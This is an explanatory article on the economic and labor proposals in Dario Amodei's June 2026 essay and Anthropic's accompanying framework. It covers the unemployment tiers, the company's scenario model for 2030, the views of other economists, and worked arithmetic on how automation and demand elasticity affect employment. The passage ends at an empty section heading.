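# Economic and labor policies in Dario Amodei's "Policy on the AI Exponential" (June 2026)

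## The essay and the policy framework published with it

*Policy on the AI Exponential* is an essay on public policy for artificial intelligence that Dario Amodei published on June 10, 2026. Amodei is co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, and was previously vice president of research at OpenAI. The second of the essay's five sections covers macroeconomics and tax. In it, Amodei warns that AI could bring very fast growth together with lasting job loss and extreme inequality, and he lists policies that might help. The other sections cover safety testing of AI models, faster approval of drugs and other inventions that AI makes possible, limits on state power, and a coalition of democracies to lead in AI.

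Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a longer document released on the same day, sets out what the US government should do at three levels of unemployment and cites evidence for and against many of the measures. Amodei covers economics much more briefly in the essay, giving most measures a clause or a sentence. He doesn't specify tax rates, benefit levels or the unemployment level at which any measure should start.

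### The economic section of the essay

Amodei begins by saying that governments have usually treated growth as fragile and assumed that reducing inequality means giving up some growth. He thinks AI may overturn this assumption, because if AI can do most mental work far better than people, growth may come easily and sharing it will be the hard part.

Before proposing any policies, Amodei clarifies his position because he believes the public has misunderstood him. He regards enduring displacement, meaning job loss after which demand for human labor stays lower, as dangerous and wants to prevent or minimize it. He writes that he gave his earlier warnings so that governments and companies could prepare. He adds that Anthropic encourages its customers to do more with their existing staff instead of only cutting costs. Yet he also sees a "decent possibility" that AI will cause significant enduring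 job loss despite these efforts, and that such loss is "an intrinsic property of the technology". If it is, incentives to keep people employed can delay the loss but not prevent it.

Amodei also argues that people who lose their work need not only an income but also meaning and agency, which he calls ultimately more important. He is optimistic that people can find these, since they still devote their lives to chess although machines play it better. But he does not think legislation can supply purpose directly. He thinks policy can slow job loss and support the people it hits, which gives society time to work out how people will find purpose. Anthropic's framework likewise concentrates on financial support because that is "the more tractable of the two problems".

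The proposals themselves fall into three groups:

- **Measurement.** Governments should expand their economic statistics to track displacement by AI. Anthropic already publishes an Economic Index of how people use Claude, but governments have kinds of data that no company has.
- **Pro-employment incentives.** These include wage insurance (a temporary payment to a displaced worker who takes a new job at lower pay), retention tax credits (tax reductions for employers that keep workers whom they might otherwise lay off), training grants, and better matching of workers to vacancies. Amodei accepts that such policies cost money and make markets less efficient. He expects productivity gains from AI to make up for it.
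- **Long-term support.** If displacement turns out to be large and demand for labor falls permanently, Amodei thinks a significant fraction of the labor force will probably need lasting income support. One option is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without a work requirement or means test. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. Another is a universal capital account, an investment account that gives each holder a share in the returns to capital.

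Amodei would adopt the measures in the first two groups now. He makes long-term support conditional and leaves open how anyone would establish that the condition holds.

### Three tiers of unemployment

Anthropic fills in some of this in the framework. It starts with groundwork the company would want in any scenario: better statistics, reporting requirements for AI companies, and a small government unit to track AI through the economy sector by sector. Anthropic also wants to repair the systems that deliver unemployment insurance (UI), the federal and state program that pays temporary benefits to people who lose their jobs. Many states still run UI on old software that could not handle the surge in claims during the pandemic.

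Three tiers come on top of this. Tier 1 describes an economy with about 5% unemployment, where the headline figures look normal but AI is eroding the value of skills that workers spent years acquiring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, gives the US rate for June 2026 as 4.2%, so Tier 1 is close to present conditions. Most Tier 1 measures help workers change jobs or encourage employers to keep them.

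In Tier 2, at about 10% unemployment, the emphasis shifts to temporary income. Anthropic proposes extending unemployment insurance automatically when unemployment rises, helping workers in the hardest-hit industries, and making monthly payments to people who have exhausted their benefits or cannot find a first job. It would also support rules and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers. These would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors.

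Tier 3 begins when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks while the economy produces record output. Anthropic does not give a figure for the unemployment threshold. US unemployment reached roughly 25% in the Great Depression and just under 15% in April 2020, so the threshold depends a good deal on which peak counts. The task in this tier is to replace income for a large share of the workforce over many years, with new taxes to pay for it. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario."

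The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, that has no job. Anthropic makes it the main trigger because the public understands it, statisticians measure it regularly, and it directly reflects the health of the labor market. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a web page that summarizes the framework and shares the essay's title, adds that if growth and unemployment speed up together, high unemployment is the strongest single sign that a large part of society is missing out.

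The rate has well-known blind spots. Take a labor force of 100 people, ten of them unemployed. If four of the ten give up looking, they drop out of the labor force, and the rate falls from 10% to 6.25% (six out of 96) although nobody has found work. People who keep their jobs at lower pay do not affect the rate at all. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch four more signals:

- labor force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work;
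- underemployment, which covers people who work fewer hours than they want;
- wages;
- the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, while the rest goes to owners of assets.

It does not specify what should happen if these get worse while unemployment stays at 5%. This is a gap, because AI could plausibly reduce pay before it reduces employment. The unemployment rate also does not show why people are out of work. It reached 10% in October 2009, during a recession unrelated to AI.

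The same unemployment rate can call for different policies depending on its cause. Economists call unemployment cyclical when firms lay people off because customers are spending less, and these jobs return when the economy recovers. Structural unemployment persists even when the economy is strong, because employers no longer want the skills that people have or want fewer people altogether. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between a temporary shock and an enduring restructuring. The government can borrow to support incomes during a temporary shock and withdraw the support as jobs return, but an enduring restructuring requires permanent programs and a permanent source of revenue.

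Some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting restructuring, because they tie income more closely to employment when, in Anthropic's view, that tie may need to loosen. The company would therefore withdraw some of the measures in the two lower tiers if the economy moves toward Tier 3. It would keep wage insurance, with higher caps and a longer duration. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot know in advance which kind of disruption is coming, and a single reading of the unemployment rate is not enough to tell.

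The table shows where each measure appears. "Candidate" marks ideas that Anthropic names for Tier 3 without recommending them.

| Measure | Essay or framework | Tier in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Better statistics on AI and jobs | Both | All |
| Modern systems for paying UI | Framework | All |
| Capital accounts | Both | 1; much larger accounts a candidate in 3 |
| Wage insurance | Both | 1; more generous in 3 |
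| Retention tax credits | Both | 1 |
| Training grants | Both | 1 |
| Job matching | Both | 1 |
| Easier occupational licensing | Framework | 1 |
| Longer UI benefits | Framework | 2 and 3 |
| Aid for workers in hard-hit industries | Framework | 2 |
| Payments for basic needs | Framework | 2; wider eligibility in 3 |
| Rules on the pace of displacement | Framework | From 2 |
| Universal basic income | Both | 3, candidate |
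| Higher capital gains tax | Both | 3, candidate |
| Taxes on AI companies or AI use | Both | 3, candidate |
| Consumption taxes, sovereign wealth funds, worker equity | Framework | 3, candidate |
| More public spending on care, teaching and similar work | Framework | 3 |

The two documents differ most clearly on capital accounts. Amodei lists them under long-term support, for a world in which demand for labor has permanently fallen. Anthropic wants to start them when unemployment reaches 5%, because an account needs years to compound, and concedes that they will not cushion job loss in the near term.

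### How the position formed

Amodei forecast large job losses before he had a policy program. In an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on May 28, 2025, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. He mostly wanted to make people aware of the danger at that point, and told the reporters, "The first step is warn." He also suggested one fiscal measure, a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue that AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. (Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes.) The five years end in May 2030, so the forecast could still prove correct, although unemployment was near 4% when its earliest date passed.

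On October 14, 2025 the company followed with a list. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) is a collection of nine policy ideas, most of them from outside economists and policy experts, in three groups by severity:

- For nearly all scenarios: training grants, tax incentives for retaining and retraining workers, the closing of corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centers and power lines.
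- For moderate disruption: aid for displaced workers on the model of the US program for people who lose jobs to foreign trade, and taxes on computing power or tokens.
- For fast disruption: sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, a value-added tax, and new kinds of revenue such as a low-rate tax on business wealth.

Anthropic said the ideas were "starting points" and did not necessarily represent its own positions. It did believe that taxes on tokens and computing power deserved serious study, even though they would reduce its revenue.

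Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about the dangers of AI in general. The essay described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" (Amodei, 2026), meaning it can replace human work in most occupations. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Amodei repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs and called for progressive taxes, either general or aimed at the profits of AI companies. He also urged the rich to give more away and employers to reassign staff before dismissing them. Kahn found the remedies more newsworthy than the warnings, and noted that the essay also served as marketing for Anthropic, which promotes itself as a safety-focused company.

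Kahn also brought up Amodei's forecast, made at the start of 2025, that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. By January 2026 that was largely true at Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was 20 to 40%. The jobs forecast likewise depends on how quickly ordinary employers adopt AI as well as on what the models can do.

By June 2026, Anthropic had adopted part of the October list as policy. It now recommends training grants and retention incentives as Tier 1 measures, and Tier 2 includes a measure similar to the aid modeled on the trade program. The framework also adds measures that were not among the nine ideas, including wage insurance, capital accounts, longer unemployment insurance and rules on the pace of displacement. Token taxes, consumption taxes and sovereign wealth funds are still only candidates, now for Tier 3. The framework omits faster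 permits, closing corporate loopholes and the business wealth tax. Anthropic is still undecided on who should pay if the help for workers becomes permanent.

Amodei's forecast became less specific in the same period. The June essay omits the 50% figure and the 10 to 20% range, and it gives no date for the job losses. Lichtenberg still considers the essay an escalation, because Amodei had sounded more hopeful about jobs in May 2026 and now suggested that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology.

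### The $350 million pledge

Anthropic said it was willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and pledged $350 million alongside the framework. Of this, $200 million goes to an Economic Futures Research Fund, which the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026). The fund grew out of a program to which Anthropic had committed $10 million in the fall of 2025.

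Anthropic published *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* on July 22, 2026. The agenda has five priorities: how firms bring AI into the workplace, how people move between jobs, income support, workers' stakes in AI-driven growth, and public investment. Most projects should cost between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could pay for between seven and 40. It will not directly fund anything below $1 million. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments may apply, but individuals may not apply on their own behalf.

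One unusual project Anthropic suggests is a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected training programs for its job seekers so that researchers could see how the programs would hold up under a major disruption. Others are guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed and cash payments that are large enough to live on and last longer than in earlier trials. Anthropic also wants evaluations of retention tax credits and capital accounts, both of which it already recommends for Tier 1, and has said it will revise its proposals as results come in.

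The remaining $150 million pays for Claude Corps, a fellowship that Anthropic announced together with the framework. It will place 1,000 people with less than two years of full-time work experience in at least 400 nonprofits for a year to help staff use Claude. Each fellow earns $85,000, so salaries total $85 million. Applications for the first 100 places closed on July 17, and those fellows will start in October 2026. Two larger intakes will follow in March and August 2027. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, said the company will decide after the first year whether to continue and expand the program (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively*).

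These sums can pay for research and a pilot, but not for carrying out the policies. One proposal on the October 2025 list, an aid program for workers displaced by automation, would start at about $700 million a year, twice the entire pledge.

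## Why fast growth could come with high inequality

Anthropic plans for unemployment above its historical peaks because Amodei doubts that AI will affect work in the way earlier machines did. He thinks that fast growth and high inequality could both follow from the same property of the technology. In the essay, Amodei argues in five steps:

1. AI becomes far better than people at most cognitive tasks.
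2. This speeds up science, technology and the running of businesses, so the economy grows very fast. AI that can build better AI could raise growth further.
3. The same breadth of ability lets AI replace human thinking in general, whereas earlier machines replaced particular skills.
4. AI changes the economy faster than workers and employers can adjust.
5. Job losses are therefore larger than in the past and may last, so the gains from growth bypass many workers.

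Amodei presents most of this as a possibility, but he has been fairly sure of the first step. Axios quoted his January 2026 claim that AI would be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues at its current pace. He calls that continued progress uncertain.

Amodei compares the usual tradeoff between growth and equality to a dial, which a government turns toward equality by taxing the rich more and toward growth by taxing them less. He fears that with powerful AI, the dial could be "stuck on the hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

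Amodei does not explain in the essay what would keep inequality high while the economy grows fast, but *The Adolescence of Technology* suggests a political reason. He argues there that democracy depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. If it no longer does, ordinary people lose their leverage while the owners of AI gain influence over policy. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US GDP, which would be $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already had about $700 billion in January 2026. He can imagine AI and chip companies worth about $30 trillion and personal fortunes well into the trillions. On this account, the obstacle to redistribution is political, since a fast-growing economy could afford it.

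### Why new work may not replace the old

The essay deals with the usual objections in a footnote that refers readers to *The Adolescence of Technology*. There Amodei starts with the history of farming. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Machines eventually did nearly all the work, people moved to factories and later to offices, and wages rose with the economy. Some critics had accused him of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. He accepts that the amount isn't fixed, but would still "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same path as farm machinery.

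Amodei's main reason is the range of work AI could disrupt. A technology that disrupted only finance would leave graduates free to enter consulting or law, which call for similar abilities, but AI could disrupt all three at once. It would also be good at the new jobs that usually appear when old ones go, whereas a threshing machine could not do the factory work that farmhands found. Earlier machines also left some part of the job to people, but AI companies look for each model's weaknesses and train the next one to overcome them, often within months.

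Amodei also worries that AI could create an unemployed or badly paid "underclass". In coding, AI went from mediocre to strong to very strong, and he sees the same progress beginning in other office work. If it continues, he thinks AI will first replace people of lower intellectual ability in every occupation, and that retraining cannot help them much. Inequality would then grow among workers as well as between workers and owners.

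The speed of AI progress is a weaker reason to expect lasting job loss. Amodei concedes that employment could still recover after a fast transition, though the transition would be more painful. But in a footnote he says that the pace of AI may overwhelm the two forces that normally restore jobs, Jevons' paradox and comparative advantage.

Jevons' paradox is the observation that total use of something may rise when it takes less to produce. If AI makes lawyers more productive and legal advice cheaper, clients may buy so much more advice that demand for lawyers rises. This can happen only while lawyers still do part of the work, because once AI does all of it, more demand for legal advice only increases demand for AI.

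Comparative advantage is harder to dismiss, because it applies even if AI is better at everything. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than anyone else would. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can write 1,000 reports or answer 2,000 letters, while a person can write one report or answer ten letters. The AI system gives up half a report for each letter it answers, while the person gives up only a tenth. The person therefore still has a job answering letters, because every ten they answer free 18 seconds of the system's time, enough for it to write five more reports.

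Amodei doubts that such a job would pay enough to live on if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. In the example, an employer would pay no more for an hour of the person's work than the cost of 18 seconds of AI time, which is five cents if AI time costs $10 an hour. If the AI system needs more than 18 seconds to explain the task and check the replies, hiring the person isn't worthwhile at any wage.

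The result depends on how scarce AI is. If chips and electricity were so scarce that an hour of AI time cost $10,000, the same hour of human work would be worth up to $50. Comparative advantage could therefore protect wages as long as demand for AI far exceeds supply. Amodei does not consider this case when he discusses the objection.

He replies to three other objections more briefly:

- Companies may adopt AI slowly. Amodei agrees that some will take years, but thinks this only buys time, because startups that use AI fully can displace slower firms.
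- Jobs may move to physical work. Machines already do much of it, he answers, and powerful AI will speed up the development of robots.
- Some work may need a human touch. He is less certain here, but doubts that there is enough of it to employ nearly everyone.

Amodei accepts that the labor market might eventually adapt, but he expects an unprecedented short-term shock even if it does. In the framework, Anthropic says that retraining, job matching and help with moving may not be enough to restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for labor across most of the economy.

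### How Anthropic's model works

Three months after the essay, economists at Anthropic and their co-authors quantified several of these steps in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). They modeled the US economy up to the start of 2030 under three scenarios: modest, substantial and extreme change. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios or present them as predictions.

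In the model, every job is a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that accompanies the report, gives the example of a nurse. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, which economists call augmentation, and it may chart vital signs by itself, which is automation. It can also create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

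Korinek and colleagues make five main assumptions about AI in 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |

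Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work in the economy that AI performs, which is 30% (50% × 60%) in the extreme scenario, 12% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the modest one. Adoption matters because, as Anton Korinek says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), even amazing AI has no economic effect if nobody uses it. Korinek and colleagues put the share for mid-2026 at 1.4% (14% × 10%), which they consider a low estimate. The extreme scenario thus requires about a twentyfold increase in three and a half years.

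The estimated gain in productivity is this share multiplied by the gain on each task and by labor's 60% share of income. For the substantial scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%, where 0.45 is the 57% gain expressed as a logarithm. GDP rises by more than this because firms also invest in more capital.

The labor market has two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of workers and are the only ones whose tasks AI affects. All other occupations, such as construction and transport, gain workers because demand for what they produce rises as the economy gets richer. The division is rough, since it puts healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, in the cognitive group, although Anthropic's web page lists nursing as a job displaced workers might move into.

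Job loss then unfolds month by month. AI lowers the demand for cognitive workers, but their wages adjust slowly, and after a year they have closed only half the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed. Firms therefore stop replacing people who quit and lay off those they still do not need. The unemployed look for work in both cognitive and other occupations, but in normal times a search outside their own group is only 17% as effective as one within it, which the economists estimate from US survey data. They lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, because managers and professionals rarely leave cognitive work and because many people would be searching at once for jobs that do not exist yet. Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations lose workers faster than other occupations hire them.

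### Three scenarios for 2030

The results in the table come from the technical report, except for GDP in dollars, which is the January 2030 figure from *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026). Wages are relative to an economy without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, trillions of 2025 dollars | 33.56 | 34.10 | 36.34 | 44.44 |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
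| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

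Only the extreme scenario resembles the essay's warning. Its growth rate is within the 10 to 20% a year that Amodei has called possible, and its unemployment rate is within the range he forecast in May 2025. In the substantial scenario, the economy would grow faster than the 4.7% reached at the height of the dot-com boom, but unemployment would stay below 5%.

In the extreme scenario, the economy is $10.9 trillion larger than it would be without AI, and practically all of the increase goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Workers earn $20.1 trillion either way, because the labor share falls from 60% of a $33.56 trillion economy to 45.2% of a $44.44 trillion one.

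The average wage nevertheless rises by 9.7%, because it covers only people with jobs. Employment falls from 96.2% of the labor force to 88.1%, a drop of about 8%, so total labor income barely rises. A large amount of income also shifts from cognitive occupations to others. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, as fewer people work there for lower wages, while workers in other occupations gain nearly the same amount. In the model, managers and software engineers lose while electricians gain, which differs from the pattern in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where the least able lose most.

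The milder scenarios also favor capital. In the substantial scenario, labor receives about $0.3 trillion of the $2.8 trillion total gain, and capital receives the rest, about nine-tenths. The labor share falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as in the four decades after 1980. Amodei's claim that growth could bypass workers therefore doesn't depend on hypergrowth, although the amounts are much smaller without it.

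The extreme scenario leaves ample money for redistribution. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without AI. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off. But they know of no precedent for transfers of that size in response to new technology, and they note that regions hurt by Chinese imports mostly went without compensation.

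Anthropic's extreme scenario also shows a weakness in the framework's tiers. Owners of capital receive practically all of the extra income, yet the scenario might not reach Tier 3 because its 11.9% unemployment, though above any annual average since the Second World War, is below the monthly peak of April 2020.

If wages adjusted faster, unemployment would reflect even less of the harm to workers. In the extreme scenario modeled by Korinek and colleagues, cognitive workers' pay falls by 42% when wages adjust immediately, but overall unemployment is only 3.1%. When wages barely adjust, cognitive workers' pay ends up slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of them are unemployed.

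### What the model leaves out

The model can be used to test whether fast growth could fail to benefit workers, but not whether job loss would be permanent, because it includes a large group of occupations that AI never affects. Displaced workers can eventually move into those occupations, and in the long run all workers earn the same wage, which typically rises because of AI. Amodei doubts that workers can rely on this kind of move into physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out advanced robots and stop at 2030 largely for that reason.

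In the model, AI also does little to speed up growth through science. Even in the extreme scenario, it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still has to wait for physical work and discoveries take time to accumulate. Nearly all the extra growth comes from automating existing work and adding capital. The economists think their estimate of this effect on science is probably a lower bound, since they omit some ways research could improve AI itself.

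Some omissions probably make the extreme scenario look too mild. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. People who lose their jobs normally spend less, which leads to more job losses. The model also assumes that displaced workers immediately earn the full wage of their new occupation, whereas research on past layoffs finds losses of 10 to 20%. However, the model also leaves out policy responses, which could make the scenario look too severe, because governments would be unlikely to do nothing while unemployment tripled.

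How much workers gain depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. Under that assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7% higher than it would be without AI. It would be 30% higher if capital were available without limit at an unchanged price, and 9% lower if a 1% price rise brought only 1% more capital.

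The worst combination for workers may be one the essay does not consider. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI advances as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as readily as in the extreme one, while capital is slow to expand. GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, yet total labor income falls. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. Economists call it "so-so automation" when a technology takes over work without making it much cheaper. Inequality would then be high, without hypergrowth to pay for a remedy.

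Anthropic asked outside economists to comment on a draft, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor of MIT, two leading researchers on automation. It did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Two of their suggestions changed the model: it now lets AI raise the return on capital, and it lets wages in the two groups diverge. Anthropic also lists criticisms that it has not yet resolved, without naming who made them:

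- The model does not follow individual workers, so it gives only a coarse picture of what losing a job costs.
- Occupations that use a lot of AI might grow instead of shrinking.
- The extreme scenario is closer to a thought experiment, while the modest one understates effects already visible in the data.
- The model omits the demand created by data center construction.
- AI may accelerate technological progress more than the model allows.

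If the second criticism is right, the main cause of unemployment in the model disappears. If the last is right, growth could be even faster than in the extreme scenario.

### What other economists expect

Acemoglu, the best-known skeptic about growth, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. He judged that most tasks within AI's reach had low value, could not yet be automated reliably, or both. Yet he thought it most plausible that labor's share of income would fall. His estimate contradicts the hypergrowth in Amodei's warning but is compatible with rising inequality.

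Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group predicted annual GDP growth of about 2.5%. The researchers then asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. This scenario assumes Amodei's first step and adds capable robots, but economists still forecast growth of only 3.5% by 2050. They also expected the richest 10% of households to own 80% of wealth by then, and labor force participation to fall from 62% to 55%.

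One reason for such caution is that tasks depend on each other. Even if AI could design a building in a minute, construction would still take months, and output can grow only as fast as the slowest essential step. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, said at a public discussion in September 2026 that these "weak links" may limit growth. At the same event, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the model, estimated that current AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. That is far above Acemoglu's estimate, but it would only return US productivity growth to its rates in the late 1990s and early 2000s. 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, reported the discussion.

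McCrory is also more moderate than Amodei about job losses in the next few years. But he accepts that standard economic models allow for explosive growth if AI begins to automate innovation (Fortune, July 2026).

Other economists take that possibility more seriously. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor. They also cite a 2024 model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless the government redistributes income. That scenario is very close to the essay's stuck dial. Korinek now leads Anthropic's work on the subject.

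Despite the uncertainty, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a short statement titled "We Must Act Now" in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Korinek, one of the organizers, compared the situation to driving in fog.

More capable AI may not settle the dispute. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. It would be more useful to know how widely firms use AI, how much it raises productivity on each task, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. Korinek and colleagues think such data may show within a year or two which scenario is closest to reality.

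## Why automating 90% of a job may not end it, and what could follow

Amodei thinks AI first makes workers more productive rather than replacing them all at once, so a job can prosper while AI does most of it and still disappear later. He explained this to the journalist Emily Chang on Bloomberg's interview program *The Circuit*. The episode, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), came out on June 10, the day he published the essay. A longer cut, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), followed on June 17.

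Chang asked Amodei whether he still expected AI to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei said he didn't know exactly, but had "the same order of concern" as a year earlier. He said that when AI does 90% of a job, people become ten times more productive in the remaining 10%. But the automated share eventually gets close to 100%, he said, and "then you have to find something else for them to do."

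Amodei gave Anthropic's software engineers as an example. Claude writes all or almost all of their code. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool Claude Code, told Chang that it had written all of his code for at least six months. Engineers still talk to users, plan, and decide what to build next, and AI makes most of them more productive. But Amodei said Anthropic was beginning to see that this may not be true for some people, because it is better "for the AI to just do the thing".

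Anthropic needs more "forward deployed engineers", who combine technical work with talking to customers. Amodei said that not every programmer would fit this role, and that he didn't know whether disruption or adaptation would win out. Anthropic is also an unusually favorable case because its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so it has many new customers who need help. A software company with flat sales would have fewer such jobs.

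### Did Amodei change his mind?

On May 5, 2026, Amodei appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, and stressed the hopeful half of the argument. He said the remaining 10% of a job "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, took this as a change of narrative. He suggested that Amodei had either updated his view or found a softer message more useful while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. In July, Lichtenberg wrote that Amodei had softened his message in May and returned to alarm in June.

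The dates complicate this account. A photo caption in the July article places the Bloomberg interview on April 30, five days before the New York event, so Amodei had already given Chang the darker half when he stressed the hopeful half in New York. He also warned there that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

Amodei had made both halves of this argument before, in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay from October 2024. In a passage that societas.online quotes, he wrote that as long as AI was better at only 90% of a job, the remaining 10% would keep almost everyone employed. He expected AI to eventually become so capable and cheap that this would no longer apply.

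Amodei's emphasis has varied more than his argument, but Lichtenberg's reading is still partly right. In the interview, Amodei thought displaced workers would "probably" have places to go as the economy grew, and that the difficulty was finding those places fast enough. The June essay gives more weight to the possibility that job loss will last.

### How the numbers work

Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work in a job, and the worker spends all their time on the rest. Output per worker is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *a*), which is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The last few percentage points raise output the most. Going from 90% to 95% doubles it, as does automating the first half of the job.

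This is a form of Amdahl's law, the principle from computer science that the part of a process you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. At the New York event, Amodei used it to explain why human work can remain important when AI does nearly everything else. But the tenfold gain is an upper limit, reached only if the automated tasks take none of the worker's time. If instructing the AI and checking its output takes a tenth of the time those tasks used to take, output rises only 5.3-fold, or 1/(0.1 + 0.09).

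A tenfold gain also means a tenth of the workers can produce the same output. Whether jobs survive depends on how much more customers buy. Amodei relied on Jevons' paradox, named after the 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, applies the idea to workers and calls it the "Jevons employment effect". Amodei credited the 90% argument to Slok and to Alex Imas of the University of Chicago.

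Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. In a simple model where elasticity is constant, wages stay the same, AI costs nothing, and the price falls in proportion to the labor needed, automating a share *a* of the work multiplies sales by (1 − *a*)^(−*e*). Each unit takes 1 − *a* times as much labor as before, so employment is multiplied by (1 − *a*)^(1 − *e*).

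The table shows employment as a multiple of its original level. In the last two columns, AI costs a tenth as much as people for the tasks it does, instead of being free.

| Elasticity | 90% automated, free AI | 99% automated, free AI | 90% automated, AI at a tenth of labor cost | 99% automated, AI at a tenth of labor cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
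| 1.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.28 |

If AI were free, employment would grow when the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. AI's cost makes the outcome much worse for workers because it keeps the product's price from falling below a tenth of its original level. Sales then level off while the labor needed per unit keeps shrinking. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, employment peaks when AI does about 78% of the work and then declines.

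Elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant when prices fall this far. Few people would want ten tax returns a year, however cheap they were, and people didn't eat ten times as much when food became cheaper to produce. If a few firms dominate a market, they may keep the savings as profit instead of cutting prices, and then sales won't grow.

The formula doesn't apply to full automation, because it assumes that each unit of output still needs some human labor. If AI is free and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, employment is 3.2 times its original level at 90% automation, 10 times at 99% and 32 times at 99.9%. At 100%, employment is zero, however much customers buy. So rising employment in an occupation is not evidence that the occupation will last.

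### Why the remaining work can become more valuable

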